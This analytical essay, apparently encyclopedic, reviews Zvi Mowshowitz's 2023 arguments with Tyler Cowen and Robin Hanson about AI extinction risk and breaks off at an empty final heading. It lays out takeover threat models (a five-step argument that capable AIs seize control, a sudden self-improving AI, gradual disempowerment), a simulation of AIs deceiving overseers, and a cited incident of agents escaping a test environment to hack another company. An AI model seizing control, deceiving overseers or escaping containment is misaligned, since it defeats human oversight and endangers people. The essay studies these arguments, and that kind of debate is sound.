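# Zvi Mowshowitz's 2023 replies to AI optimists: Cowen, Hanson and Andreessen

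## Mowshowitz's 2023 newsletter and its section on people not worried about AI

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who has published a long weekly roundup of AI news and argument on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, since February 2023. He thinks that AI more capable than people could well kill everyone, a danger usually called extinction risk, but he gave space in each roundup to people who disagreed. In 2023 he argued at greatest length with Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, both economists at George Mason University, and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Cowen held that nobody can usefully predict where such a technology leads, Hanson that machine descendants might acceptably replace biological humans, and Andreessen that talk of risk mostly holds back progress. These arguments grew out of the roundups, which show how Mowshowitz usually treated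 opponents.

In July 2023, Mowshowitz told the podcaster Nathan Labenz how the newsletter began, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*. He had learned about AI risk long before, through the "Foom" debate, in which Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, disagreed over whether one AI system might improve itself suddenly and very fast. Mowshowitz thought his mathematics was too weak for the research of that period, so he left the problem to others. He was a competitive gamer, then a trader, and tried to start a few businesses. In 2020 he began writing about Covid, and the blog became a job. When the pandemic wound down, he joked on Twitter that weekly AI posts would replace the weekly Covid posts. Readers said they wanted them, and he had written more than 10,000 words a week since.

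In 2023 Mowshowitz was enthusiastic about present AI but dreaded what would follow it. He told Labenz that language models such as GPT-4 were "almost entirely positive" and that most fears about their misuse were overblown. He also strongly favored economic growth, and complained in the roundups that society had so many veto points that it could hardly build a house, a wind farm or a power line.

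Mowshowitz expected disaster by default once AI passed human level. People will give AI systems goals with "most" in them (the most money, the most dates), and gathering resources and power helps a system achieve such goals. If the system is also faster than people, easy to copy and better at getting results, it ends up holding the resources. Nobody knew how to set a system's goals reliably, or which goals would be safe to set. In his interview, Mowshowitz attributed about half of imagined catastrophes to a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI do what its makers intend, and the other half to people specifying something that dooms them even though alignment succeeds. He thought a foom, or sudden rise in AI capability, was less likely than a gradual one, so his case did not depend on it. When asked for a probability of doom, he said 50%, and added that few decisions would differ between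 10% and 90%.

### How the roundups were built

Mowshowitz gathered links from Twitter lists and news feeds and sorted them into sections. He reproduced each post or passage, usually verbatim, and added a comment underneath, anything from a joke to several paragraphs of argument. *AI #1* dealt mostly with the threats and declarations of love that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was sending to users. In it, he called himself an amateur and warned that he would sometimes state his beliefs without defending them.

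That first issue had a single heading for poor arguments about safety, "Bad Don't-Kill-Everyone-ism Takes Ho!", and not the paired sections that came later. By April, *AI #6* had a section called "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone", which became "Killing Us" in *AI #13* in May. In early June Mowshowitz added a matching section, "Other People Are Not Worried About AI Killing Everyone". He kept that wording a week later in *AI #15*, but by the end of August, in *AI #27*, he had changed it to "Not As Worried". He left the second heading out of one issue in late October. In *AI #156 Part 2*, from 2026, he used "Not Worried" again, for Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

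The wording with the extra "As" was more accurate. In early June, the "not worried" included Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who, by Mowshowitz's summary, thought the right amount of worry was clearly not zero. *AI #27* put Roon under the worried heading instead, as "the better critic we need".

### One week's entries

The fourteenth roundup came out at the start of June 2023, in the same week as the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence letter that the non-profit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May. Its signatories wanted governments and societies everywhere to treat the danger of extinction from AI as seriously as they treat pandemics and nuclear war. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning. Some critics saw the letter as marketing. The law professor Ryan Calo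 suggested that talk of a far-fetched danger made the companies' products look powerful and drew attention from their harm to workers and privacy. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, replied that more than 250 of the signatories were university professors with no product to sell. His reply rebuts the marketing charge for most of the signatories, but not for the three executives.

That week's section opened with a *Forbes* interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for early work on neural networks. Schmidhuber expected AIs to become smarter than people, set their own goals and spread through the cosmos, and he thought that those who warned of this mostly wanted publicity. Mowshowitz called the interview "kind of a Lovecraftian horror". The two men nearly agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether such a future would be bad. Mowshowitz offered no counter-argument,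 so readers who did not already share his horror were given no reason to. He answered Hanson's case for AI successors at greater length in the same section.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, had argued in a post that AI should go faster because it would help with dangers to "large parts of humanity": the next pandemic, climate change and another asteroid. Mowshowitz focused on the asteroid. "It proves that the person is not doing math", he wrote, and he was right about the arithmetic. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs comes about once in a hundred million years, or one chance in a million per century, so speeding up AI to prevent one makes sense only if AI adds less risk than that. But the asteroid was the weakest of Ng's three examples. Mowshowitz conceded that someone who named pandemics or climate change might merely be getting the sums wrong, and he did not do those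 sums himself. He also quoted a more central question from Yudkowsky: should the argument persuade anyone who already thinks superhuman AI will probably kill everyone? It should not, so Ng's case depended on an estimate of AI risk that he did not give in his post.

Mowshowitz gave one sentence to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models. It reported that Marcus thought his own forecasting record was good and human-level AI was still distant, and Mowshowitz did not reply to these views. The entry was also misleading, because Marcus doubted the technology but still worried about it. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #27*, Marcus wanted regulation to depend on the harm a system might do, and doubted that good AI could soon defend people against bad AI.

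Brian Chau, a technology writer, made the week's most testable claim, that AI progress would soon slow and follow an S-curve because many of its drivers had reached their limits. He began with an article on hardware. Mowshowitz replied that money and attention were growing by orders of magnitude, that untried algorithmic improvements were everywhere, and that hardware had often seemed to reach its limits and then improved anyway.

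Chau's forecast has failed. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), the AI evaluation group METR reported on models' "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, it was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR measures what models can do, not how chips improve, so Chau may still have been right about some hardware limits, but Mowshowitz correctly predicted that they would not slow the models.

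Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, argued that ageing countries need AI to do more of the work. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a good reason to deploy ordinary AI tools, but he thought Krishna went too far in treating it as "not an option" to do without that automation. He also denied that ageing populations offered any protection against extinction, since a shortage of children would not make a dangerous AI spare people.

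### Bensinger's three positions

The same issue carried a classification by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. Bensinger thought that "AGI will go fine" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) stood for three different beliefs:

- **Business as usual:** AGI will not be very capable, will not improve very fast, and will not be too disruptive or too hard to regulate and make safe.
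- **All superintelligences are good:** AGI may be able to kill everyone but will not choose to, because very smart minds are nice. In another version, if it does kill everyone, that is for the best.
- **Blind empiricism:** guessing about future dangers is unscientific, so developers should press on and deal with harms after they happen.

He allowed for mixed views, such as that a random superintelligence would be dangerous but ordinary conditions will last long enough for people to make AGI safe. Mowshowitz called the scheme "broadly correct".

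Bensinger's scheme fits only some of that week's entries. Schmidhuber and Hanson belong with the believers in good superintelligence, Hanson in the version that accepts replacement. Jeni Tennison, a specialist in data policy, clearly belongs under business as usual. She objected that people and companies already do the dangerous things that a new paper proposed testing AI models for. Ng probably belongs there too, although his post compared risks, and Bensinger had no category for someone who grants a danger but thinks the benefits outweigh it. Roon, who wrote a week later that "you have to stare existential risk in the face and do it anyways", didn't fit for the same reason. Chau, who is worried about AGI but expects it late, fits nowhere. Marcus's one sentence was also about timing. The scheme sorts beliefs about what AGI will do, but much of the disagreement in June 2023 was over when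 it would arrive.

None of the entries was a plain case of blind empiricism. Beside the list, Mowshowitz quoted Yudkowsky's complaint that people apply it selectively. They reject arguments for danger because the danger has not been observed, then accept arguments for safety that also lack observations. One example is the claim by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that superintelligences will be easy to regulate because corporate law works on corporations. Cowen's argument from uncertainty is closest to this position, and Mowshowitz was already disputing it that spring.

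### When to stop answering

Mowshowitz had so much material each week that he needed a rule for leaving people out, as his treatment of the technology commentator Mike Solana illustrates. In February he had cited Solana with approval on the Bing chatbot. In June Solana wrote that nobody really feared extinction apart from "a handful of Bay Area rationalists", and that the signatories were lying to seem important. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #15* that he was putting Solana on his "ok we are done here" list for the topic of AI "before it gets repetitive", except when Solana was funny.

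Mowshowitz did not put writers on the list for disagreement alone. Solana had called the other side liars, and Mowshowitz expected to hear that accusation again. In the same issue, he set a very high bar for accusing anyone of bad faith and thought his newsletters had met it exactly once. He had also just deleted his detailed replies to two posts by thinkers he respected, because he had decided that point-by-point rebuttal missed what was going on. He gave Andreessen's new essay a short entry that week and promised a theory about the motives behind it.

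Although Mowshowitz dismissed Solana, Solana had asked a good question: why do developers carry on if they believe their work may kill everyone? Mowshowitz agreed that people should keep asking them this. Several sections earlier, he had printed a list of possible answers by Daniel Eth, an AI researcher, but he did not point Solana to it. One answer was that AGI is inevitable and it is better to build it oneself than to let someone else do it. The ban was not strict, since Solana was back in the newsletter by October, mocking the critics of Andreessen's second essay.

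### What to call them

People worried about AI already had a nickname, "doomers", and Yudkowsky asked for a name for the unworried that was as short and no ruder. He thought "AI lemmings" less polite and "AI utopians" inaccurate. The best Mowshowitz could come up with was "Faithers", which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had also suggested. Readers added "Vroomers", "Sunnysiders" and "Deniers", and one commenter reported that Cowen had used "Doers" in an email.

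One reader objected to all such names, saying they treat the debate as settled when even the better-argued premises of the worried remain open. The reader cited the orthogonality thesis (that high intelligence can go with almost any goal) and instrumental convergence (that most goals give an agent reason to seek power). Climate science rests on an enormous number of measurements, while the reader put the evidence on AI doom at perhaps a hundred data points. Another reader replied that the confident dismissal was coming from people who said AI posed no extinction risk, and that any informed person who rejected the Statement on AI Risk was being irrational.

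The two were closer than they sounded, since the first reader also accepted the Statement. "Denier" is a fair name for someone who gives extinction no chance, but not for someone who doubts that doom is likely. "Faither" is also unfair, because it implies that the other side has no reasons, and Roon, Chau and Marcus all had some. Mowshowitz came to prefer "the worried" and "the unworried", which at least describe an attitude without dismissing it.

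### What short excerpts leave out

Mowshowitz quoted his opponents in their own words, so readers could see what Ng had posted and judge whether the asteroid remark deserved the reply it got. Writing weekly also let him follow someone over time. When Ng asked whom he should talk to about extinction risk, and then discussed it with Bengio, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #15* that this "definitely counts as real inquiry".

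The section draws on whatever circulates on Twitter, where the best version of an argument seldom appears. Alyssa Vance, whom Mowshowitz quoted in early June, said that serious attempts to refute the case for AI risk did exist, but that name-calling outnumbered them a thousand to one. A roundup drawn from Twitter will therefore contain mostly bad arguments, even if good ones exist elsewhere. Mowshowitz also worked in haste, which made the problem worse. He disputed Tennison's reading of the paper on dangerous abilities while admitting that he had not yet had time to evaluate its details. In November, in *AI #37*, he promised to raise his threshold for including or discussing anything, and swore that this time he meant it.

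A short excerpt can also hide the actual point of disagreement. Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that any debate about AI involves some twenty unclear questions, and one never knows which of them the other person answers differently. Ng, for example, also wrote a longer letter, *Existential Risk I Don't Get It*, in which he reviewed other people's arguments and said he was more worried about jobs than Andreessen was. His main complaint there was that regulators have less time for privacy, transparency or antitrust if they spend it on keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, which no nuclear power has publicly considered. Pointing out how rarely asteroids strike does not answer that argument, because it does not address how governments divide their attention.

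## Tyler Cowen's argument from uncertainty and Mowshowitz's reply

Cowen made his case on 27 March in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he writes with Alex Tabarrok. Unlike many people who weren't worried about AI, he expected it to upend most people's lives. He argued that America should build it even though nobody could know how it would change them.

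Cowen began by arguing that almost every living American has spent their life in a bubble "outside of history". American dominance had kept them physically safe, and no truly radical technology had disrupted their lives. He expected AI to end the technological calm soon, and thought the conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan might end the physical safety as well.

Cowen's next premise was that nobody foresees what a radical technology will do, though people can imperfectly predict the short term. The printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea this would happen, and nobody foresaw the effects of fire or fossil fuels either. Cowen thought anyone replaying history would still accept the press without hesitation.

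From this he concluded that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario, including extinction, is a distant possibility. He added that destruction is much easier to describe than a complicated, coherent world, so people who argue about the future from scratch become more pessimistic the longer they continue. He therefore declined to debate the details of AI risk, though he supported research on alignment and had funded some through his grant program, Emergent Ventures.

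Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replied that the calm was ending anyway, so nobody could choose to avoid the uncertainty. The remaining question was whether people would get something in return, and he thought AI offered a great deal, including help with other existential risks. He also thought it might prolong American dominance. If America waited, he argued, it would face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no hope of an international agreement when governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization.

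Much of this comes from Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), where he argues that people should care deeply about the distant future but cannot trace the remote effects of most of what they do. They should therefore pursue a goal with benefits large enough to matter despite that uncertainty. Cowen chooses sustained economic growth, limited by respect for human rights, because small differences in the growth rate compound into enormous ones. Mowshowitz read the AI post as an application of the book. But the book is about *sustainable* growth, and in it Cowen also asks how to make civilization more stable. Extinction would end growth for good, so the book's framework supports going ahead with AI only if the risk is small or nobody can reduce it. Cowen needed the premise about uncertainty to rule out a large risk that people could reduce.

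### Mowshowitz's reply on history

Mowshowitz went through the post almost line by line and agreed with much of it. He thought nearly every invention of the past 10,000 years had been good, and so had most of those that societies suppressed, with exceptions such as bioweapons. He would have applied Cowen's whole argument to GPT-4.

Mowshowitz did not think his lifetime had been calm, however. People had gone from using rotary telephones to spending most of the day online, and in March 2020 Covid had changed daily life faster than any earlier event he could find. The disagreement was minor, since he agreed that none of these changes had prepared anyone for AI.

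Mowshowitz replied that the printing press changed life so slowly that a European could have lived for decades after 1440 and barely noticed it. He also thought that even with fire, someone could have predicted in broad terms that humans would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. The Greeks told almost this story about Prometheus, whose gift of fire let humans displace the gods. The example shows that a broad forecast could have been right, but it is weaker than Mowshowitz made it sound. The Greeks told the story long after humans had mastered fire, so it isn't evidence that anyone made such a forecast in time.

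### The default argument

Against the claim that every AI future is distant, Mowshowitz set the reasoning behind his expectation of disaster by default, which has five steps:

1. People build minds that are smarter and faster than their own and easy to copy.
2. Somebody gives one of these minds an ambitious goal and lets it act. People were already turning GPT models into agents in March 2023.
3. Taking control is the most reliable way to achieve almost any such goal.
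4. A mind with these advantages is able to take control, and does.
5. Few goals require keeping humans alive or preserving what they value, so most of these futures are very bad for people.

Mowshowitz called this a broad prediction because no step depends on a particular company, weapon or date, or on whether the AI improves itself. He ranked it not far below the rule that raising a price lowers the quantity sold. An economist can likewise predict that a rent cap will cause a shortage without knowing which tenants won't find a flat.

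The distinction exposes a gap in Cowen's reasoning, because we can't infer the total risk from the fact that each possible future is unlikely. Suppose there are a hundred possible futures, all of them distant, each with a probability of 1%. The risk is 60% if humans lose control in sixty of them, but 3% if they lose control in three.

A broad argument can still be wrong, though. Mowshowitz did little more to support the fourth step than assert that the system will have the power. The third step assumes that AIs pursue goals single-mindedly and that many AIs with different owners will not hold each other in check. He also asked readers to consider the range of possible minds, or of possible arrangements of matter, nearly all of which would be worthless by human standards. But companies train AIs on human writing and select for behavior they like, rather than picking minds at random. The alignment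 problem is whether that selection reaches a system's goals, which counting possible minds cannot settle.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. The default argument concerns direction, so a slow arrival would not refute it, though it would give people more time to prevent one of its steps from coming true.

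### The airplane and China

Mowshowitz would not board Cowen's plane even if he were 90% confident that it could land. If everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on airplane safety first. He conceded that permanent stasis was impossible and that nobody was going to prevent GPT-5. But Cowen had offered only two options, stasis or taking the plunge, and had left out waiting to fly on a better plane.

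Mowshowitz objected that competition with China has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. To illustrate, he used figures he expressly did not endorse, supposing a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it. America might then be right to go first, but it should do so with a heavy heart and should not treat the 50% as undefined "and therefore almost zero".

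His figures do not show that racing is better either. Suppose that building slowly would cut the American risk to 20% but give China a 50% chance of finishing first. The overall risk would be half of 20% plus half of 75%, or 47.5%, which is slightly lower than the risk from racing. If China's chance of winning were a little higher, racing would be less risky. The China argument therefore depends on the kind of estimates that Cowen said nobody could make.

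Cowen was right to expect no agreement soon. Three years later, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) still saw little sign of one. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* described two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Mowshowitz had doubted that China could do much more than imitate, but even if he was right, imitation has been enough to keep the race between the superpowers going.

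### Five disagreements

Mowshowitz ended by listing where he and Cowen parted. The labels in the last column are not his.

| Question | Cowen | Mowshowitz | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely are particular stories of rapid ruin, such as an AI that wins before anyone knows there is a fight? | Distant | The natural default, though not 99% certain | Fact |
| Are most other futures with very powerful AI bad? | The good will considerably outweigh the bad | Yes, by his own values | Fact and values |
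| Can anyone usefully predict beyond the short term? | No | Yes, though it is hard to act on | Method |
| Is it too late to slow down or deal with China? | Yes | Unproven, and believing it makes the race worse | Fact |
| Were recent decades calm, and does the end of the calm justify a large risk? | Yes, as Mowshowitz read him | No | Fact and values |

The disagreement over method matters most, because if Cowen is right about prediction, nobody can answer the first two questions. Mowshowitz replied that uncertainty weakens specific scenarios much more than the broad claim. He also granted that someone content for strange, intelligent machines to replace humanity need not call that doom. Hanson took that view, but Cowen did not.

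### Does uncertainty imply safety?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied less politely in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. He defined the fallacy as reasoning that a situation is completely uncertain and "therefore, it'll be fine". He also considered three better arguments that Cowen might have meant.

Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions rarely kill everyone, so the base rate is near zero. Alexander replied that one could equally count the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species appeared, each of which, by his account, ended with the older species wiped out. Perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of a great many possibilities. Alexander responded with the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, but thinking up additional harmless explanations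 doesn't make the ship safer. Or perhaps Cowen thought that an unproven danger should be treated as zero risk, as some doctors did early in 2020 when no study had yet shown that the coronavirus spread between people.

The charge fits part of the post. Cowen expected upheaval and never wrote that AI would be fine, and his case for going ahead also rested on China and on the end of the calm. But he did move from "nobody can predict this" to "distant possibility", which is the mistake in the starship example. He also predicted that the good would considerably outweigh the bad, which he could not justify as a radical agnostic.

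Alexander's rule that a person totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability is also flawed. Applied to "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little", it gives three mutually exclusive outcomes a total probability of 150%. Neither side can get a probability from ignorance alone. Alexander reached his own estimate of 33% by thinking about the question, and it was fair of him to ask Cowen for one.

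Uncertainty should also make pessimists less confident. If people build the minds in the default argument's first step, and each of the other four steps is 95% likely once the previous one has happened, the chance of disaster by this route is about 81%. At 80% each it is 41%, and at 60% it is 13%. Real doubt about every step therefore rules out near-certain doom, but the risk is still far larger than anyone would accept in an airplane. The default argument is still a reason for serious concern, which is all Mowshowitz needed, since he didn't claim anything close to certainty.

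Many researchers hold views in this range. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Cowen could answer that these researchers cannot foresee the future either, but by that reasoning he has no better grounds for calling the risk "distant" than they have for putting it at 10%.

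### Aschenbrenner's middle position

Cowen complained that the replies ignored history and China. This was not quite fair to Mowshowitz, who had discussed both. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher who had debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference, tried to argue from Cowen's own premises. He agreed that America must beat China and that no specific scenario deserved much weight. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years.

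Mowshowitz compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, false alarms nearly set off launches, and nobody needed a detailed theory of the future to want reliable command and control. He argued that advanced AI would be a more powerful weapon and that its builders did not know how to control it. Cowen's examples concern the long-run effects of a technology, while this comparison concerns whether a machine will do what its operators tell it. Engineers can say that a reactor design may melt down without forecasting how nuclear power will affect society.

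Aschenbrenner proposed a huge program of alignment research, modelled on the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines, along with independent audits. Companies would promise not to release a model that had catastrophic abilities and failed its safety checks. He also reminded Cowen that a year earlier Cowen had dismissed forecasts of AI progress as equally impossible, and had been wrong. Many of the people who got those forecasts right were now worried about controlling AI. Their record is some reason to take that worry seriously, though predicting that models will improve is a different skill from predicting what they will do with power. Aschenbrenner also left a tension in his plan unresolved, because the harder America races, the less time its researchers have to solve the control problem.

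### The request for a model

In May 2023 Cowen changed his approach when he went on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to the show's summary, reproduced in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too ready to empower the state. According to the excerpts in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world would end. He said that Covid and climate change had models whose assumptions anyone could inspect and test against data, but that after twenty years of discussion about AI, "there isn't a single model done".

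Some readers pointed to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in a 2021 report had split the route to catastrophe into six steps and multiplied their probabilities, reaching about 5% by 2070. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith states his assumptions openly, as Cowen wanted, but his probabilities are judgments, not measurements. One reader built a small simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once they can deceive their overseers. The reader reported that Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence. Another reader thought any model would be "pretense of knowledge", a phrase from Friedrich Hayek, whom Cowen had invoked in March against people worried about AI.

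That last answer shows that Cowen's request for a model fits awkwardly with his post. If nobody can foresee such futures, nobody can build the model either, so the lack of one isn't evidence of safety. Cowen's point about openness is better, since a model lets critics challenge one assumption at a time. Models also suit some parts of the problem more than others. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but people who want to know whether a government will start a war ask experts and run war games.

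*The Economics of p(doom)*, a later paper by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, weighs scenarios of extinction against scenarios of economic growth. Such work can show how much safety is worth at a given level of risk, but it does not provide the tested causal process that Cowen asked for.

### Cowen's position in 2025 and 2026

Cowen has since become much less agnostic. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released in January 2025, he noted that interest rates and share prices looked "startlingly normal" and that experts on growth did not expect a sudden acceleration. In a keynote featured in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he estimated that human bottlenecks would limit AI to raising annual growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. In 2023 he had said that no one was good at this kind of forecast, about the medium-term effects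 of a radical technology.

In his reply to the 2025 interview, Mowshowitz called Cowen an excellent thinker about worlds in which AI remains a tool. But he wrote that Cowen now asserted that much greater intelligence would not matter much and that the world would keep following the ordinary rules of economics. By 2025 their dispute had shifted from whether anyone could predict AI's effects to whose prediction was right.

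Cowen has hardly changed his views on China and slowing down AI. In a March 2026 column in The Free Press, he warned that America's enemies would not slow down even if the US government did. Asked that summer what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered in The Free Press, "Not much." Yet he also signed a statement, discussed on the Cato Institute's podcast, saying that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and that society needs "guardrails" to steer it. The signatories were mainly concerned about large-scale job losses, not extinction.

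In August 2026 Cowen pressed people worried about AI to bet on their beliefs. His *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) advises them to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out if share prices fall far enough, and to keep the rest of their money invested. The science writer Tom Chivers had objected that he expected AI to enrich the economy, with some chance that it would kill everyone, and that he couldn't collect on a bet if he were dead. Cowen answered that most bad scenarios would first bring visible catastrophes, during which the options could be sold at a profit. He suggested that people who wouldn't buy them might not really expect disaster.

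The inference is weak, because the default argument does not predict a crash. In that argument, AI systems gain control by being more useful than people, and their owners may grow richer until late in the process. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, recalled that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying shares in Nvidia, and that it had paid off well.

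Cowen was more persuasive in *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), where he answered a critic who thought AIs would control all infrastructure before anyone worried about a takeover. Cowen pointed out that the critic was already worried. If the evidence is good enough to convince one person now, investors should notice as more of it arrives, and someone who expects them to miss it until the end has to explain why. This is a problem for any prediction of a takeover without warning, including Mowshowitz's particular stories of rapid ruin, in which an AI may win before anyone knows there is a fight. Mowshowitz's broad argument doesn't depend on surprise, and it is consistent with investors seeing the change coming and still bidding up the shares.

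## Robin Hanson's case for accepting AI successors and Mowshowitz's reply

Unlike Cowen, Hanson has never been reluctant to predict. He worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes in detail an economy run by computer emulations of human brains. In March 2023 he forecast that within the next few centuries the world economy would go through a transition of about a decade, then double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He thought AI was the most likely cause.

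Hanson still opposed slowing AI down, for two reasons. He thought an AI was very unlikely to suddenly seize power and kill everyone. He also thought that if AIs gradually took over from humans, people should treat them as descendants rather than invaders.

### The case against a sudden takeover

Most of Hanson's factual argument was against foom, which he said would require several unlikely things to happen together. A small project would have to find an extraordinarily powerful innovation and keep rivals from using it while its system grew. The system would have to manage its own enormous coordination problems and be an agent with plans, not a tool. Its goals would also have to change radically without its owners noticing. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he put the chance of all this at much less than one percent.

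Such a low figure depends partly on the conditions being independent. Hanson observed that advances rarely come in one big jump, rarely improve abilities across the board, and rarely stay secret within one project for long. If each of these exceptions happens one time in ten, independently of the others, all three coincide one time in a thousand. But one reader pointed out that a method that let an AI improve itself would probably be both sudden and broad, which would bring the figure closer to one in a hundred.

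Hanson also argued from history. Farming and industry may each have begun with a single innovation, but large parts of the world grew together, and no tiny part exterminated the rest. He noted that waves of anxiety about automation had come roughly every three decades since the 1930s, and each had been wrong. But those waves were mostly about jobs, so they are weak evidence about whether people can control a machine more capable than they are. He had a better example in nuclear power, which fear of nightmare scenarios had kept from most of its potential for seventy years. He expected precaution to stop AI in the same way, not merely delay it. That would be a real loss if people had overestimated the danger, but the prospect of that loss does not affect how large the danger is.

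Some of Hanson's reassurances have aged badly. He relied on owners to test and monitor their systems closely, but *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (Page, 2026) cites a recent incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, his August 2023 essay for Quillette, Hanson also wrote that AIs were at least decades from replacing humans on most job tasks. That looks much less likely given the progress METR has since measured.

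The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that Hanson saw AIs only as controllable tools or as sentient agents with rights. Miller thought the most dangerous systems of the next decade or so would fall in between, being powerful but taking orders too literally. In his example, a government in a crisis tells a cyberwarfare agent to degrade an enemy's ability to inflict damage. The agent attacks dams, power plants and traffic systems, millions die within hours, and the enemy releases an agent of its own. This could happen without foom. Hanson had suggested liability law and compulsory insurance for failures that hurt outsiders, which might restrain a company but would do little to restrain a government at war. However, Miller's scenario depends as much on human haste as on AI, and the war it describes would not necessarily lead to extinction.

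### Would AIs respect human property?

Mowshowitz's default argument does not depend on foom either, so Hanson's account of gradual change matters more to their dispute. Hanson expected many firms to supply competing AIs, and he thought law and competition would push those AIs to behave well. He expected AIs and their owners to grow richer than everyone else, so he recommended insurance that would pay out if AI suddenly took most jobs. He also thought people should not enslave AIs that might resent it, because a revolt would be more dangerous than letting them be free.

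To explain why AIs would not simply take everything, Hanson pointed out that working adults could kill all the retirees today and take their savings. In his view, the main deterrents are the threat of punishment and the fear that whoever joins one such grab may be the target of the next. But workers also expect to become retirees one day, which gives them a personal stake in protecting retirees that AIs would not have in protecting humans.

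In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Carlsmith raised the more general concern that laws and social norms may no longer protect humans once AIs hold most of the hard power. He also thought Hanson moved too quickly from claiming that companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy to claiming that AIs will have humanlike values.

One reader of the essay defended Hanson by arguing that AIs would not unite against humans. The reader argued that clever people could in principle defeat everyone else but have never united to try, and that an AI plotting a revolt would risk exposure each time it recruited another. This is a good reason to doubt a coordinated revolt, but humans could also lose control without one, as AIs take over more of the work and decisions. Researchers call this "gradual disempowerment", and one of them called it "a civilization-scale problem" in CBS News' *The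 AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026).

### The argument about descendants

Hanson agreed that humans might slowly lose their central place, but he doubted that this was worse than what would happen without AI. He gave the first three steps of his argument in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a blog post from the spring of 2023, and the others in the Quillette essays:

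1. Human cultures are very plastic, and over the past 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
2. That pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.
3. Even without AI, people's descendants will therefore soon have very different values, perhaps while the older generation is still alive and weaker than they are.
4. To avoid this, humanity would have to stop changing, or create central powers that could control change worldwide and allow only what was widely approved.
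5. AIs will be descendants too, because they will inherit human culture, which has mattered more than DNA in human evolution for at least ten thousand years.
6. Anyone who accepts changed values in human descendants but fears them in AIs is therefore "othering" the AIs, partly out of prejudice against "a metal mind".

In April, Hanson conceded that worldwide control might be worth considering. By June, in Mowshowitz's summary, Hanson was saying that only universal mind control and giving up space colonization could prevent the drift that natural selection would otherwise cause. That may be true over millions of years, but over the next century, when AI might kill people alive now, people could do a great deal short of world government to influence what AIs value.

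The fifth step is the weakest. Hanson defined "genes" as whatever parts of a person code for their own and their descendants' behavior. An AI that people have taught to value laughter, friendship or democracy would then carry human genes. He also wrote that natural selection does not approve of favoring one's own generation over later ones. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, criticizes this passage in particular. Under a definition this loose, a novelist's readers are also the novelist's descendants, but few novelists would accept readers as a substitute for their children. Natural selection is also not a moral authority, since contraception would be a mistake by its standard.

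It is also unclear how long AIs would keep what they inherit. In a debate that Lantz recounts in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson's most confident prediction is that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. If he is right, AIs will keep love and laughter only as long as these are useful to them.

### Mowshowitz's replies

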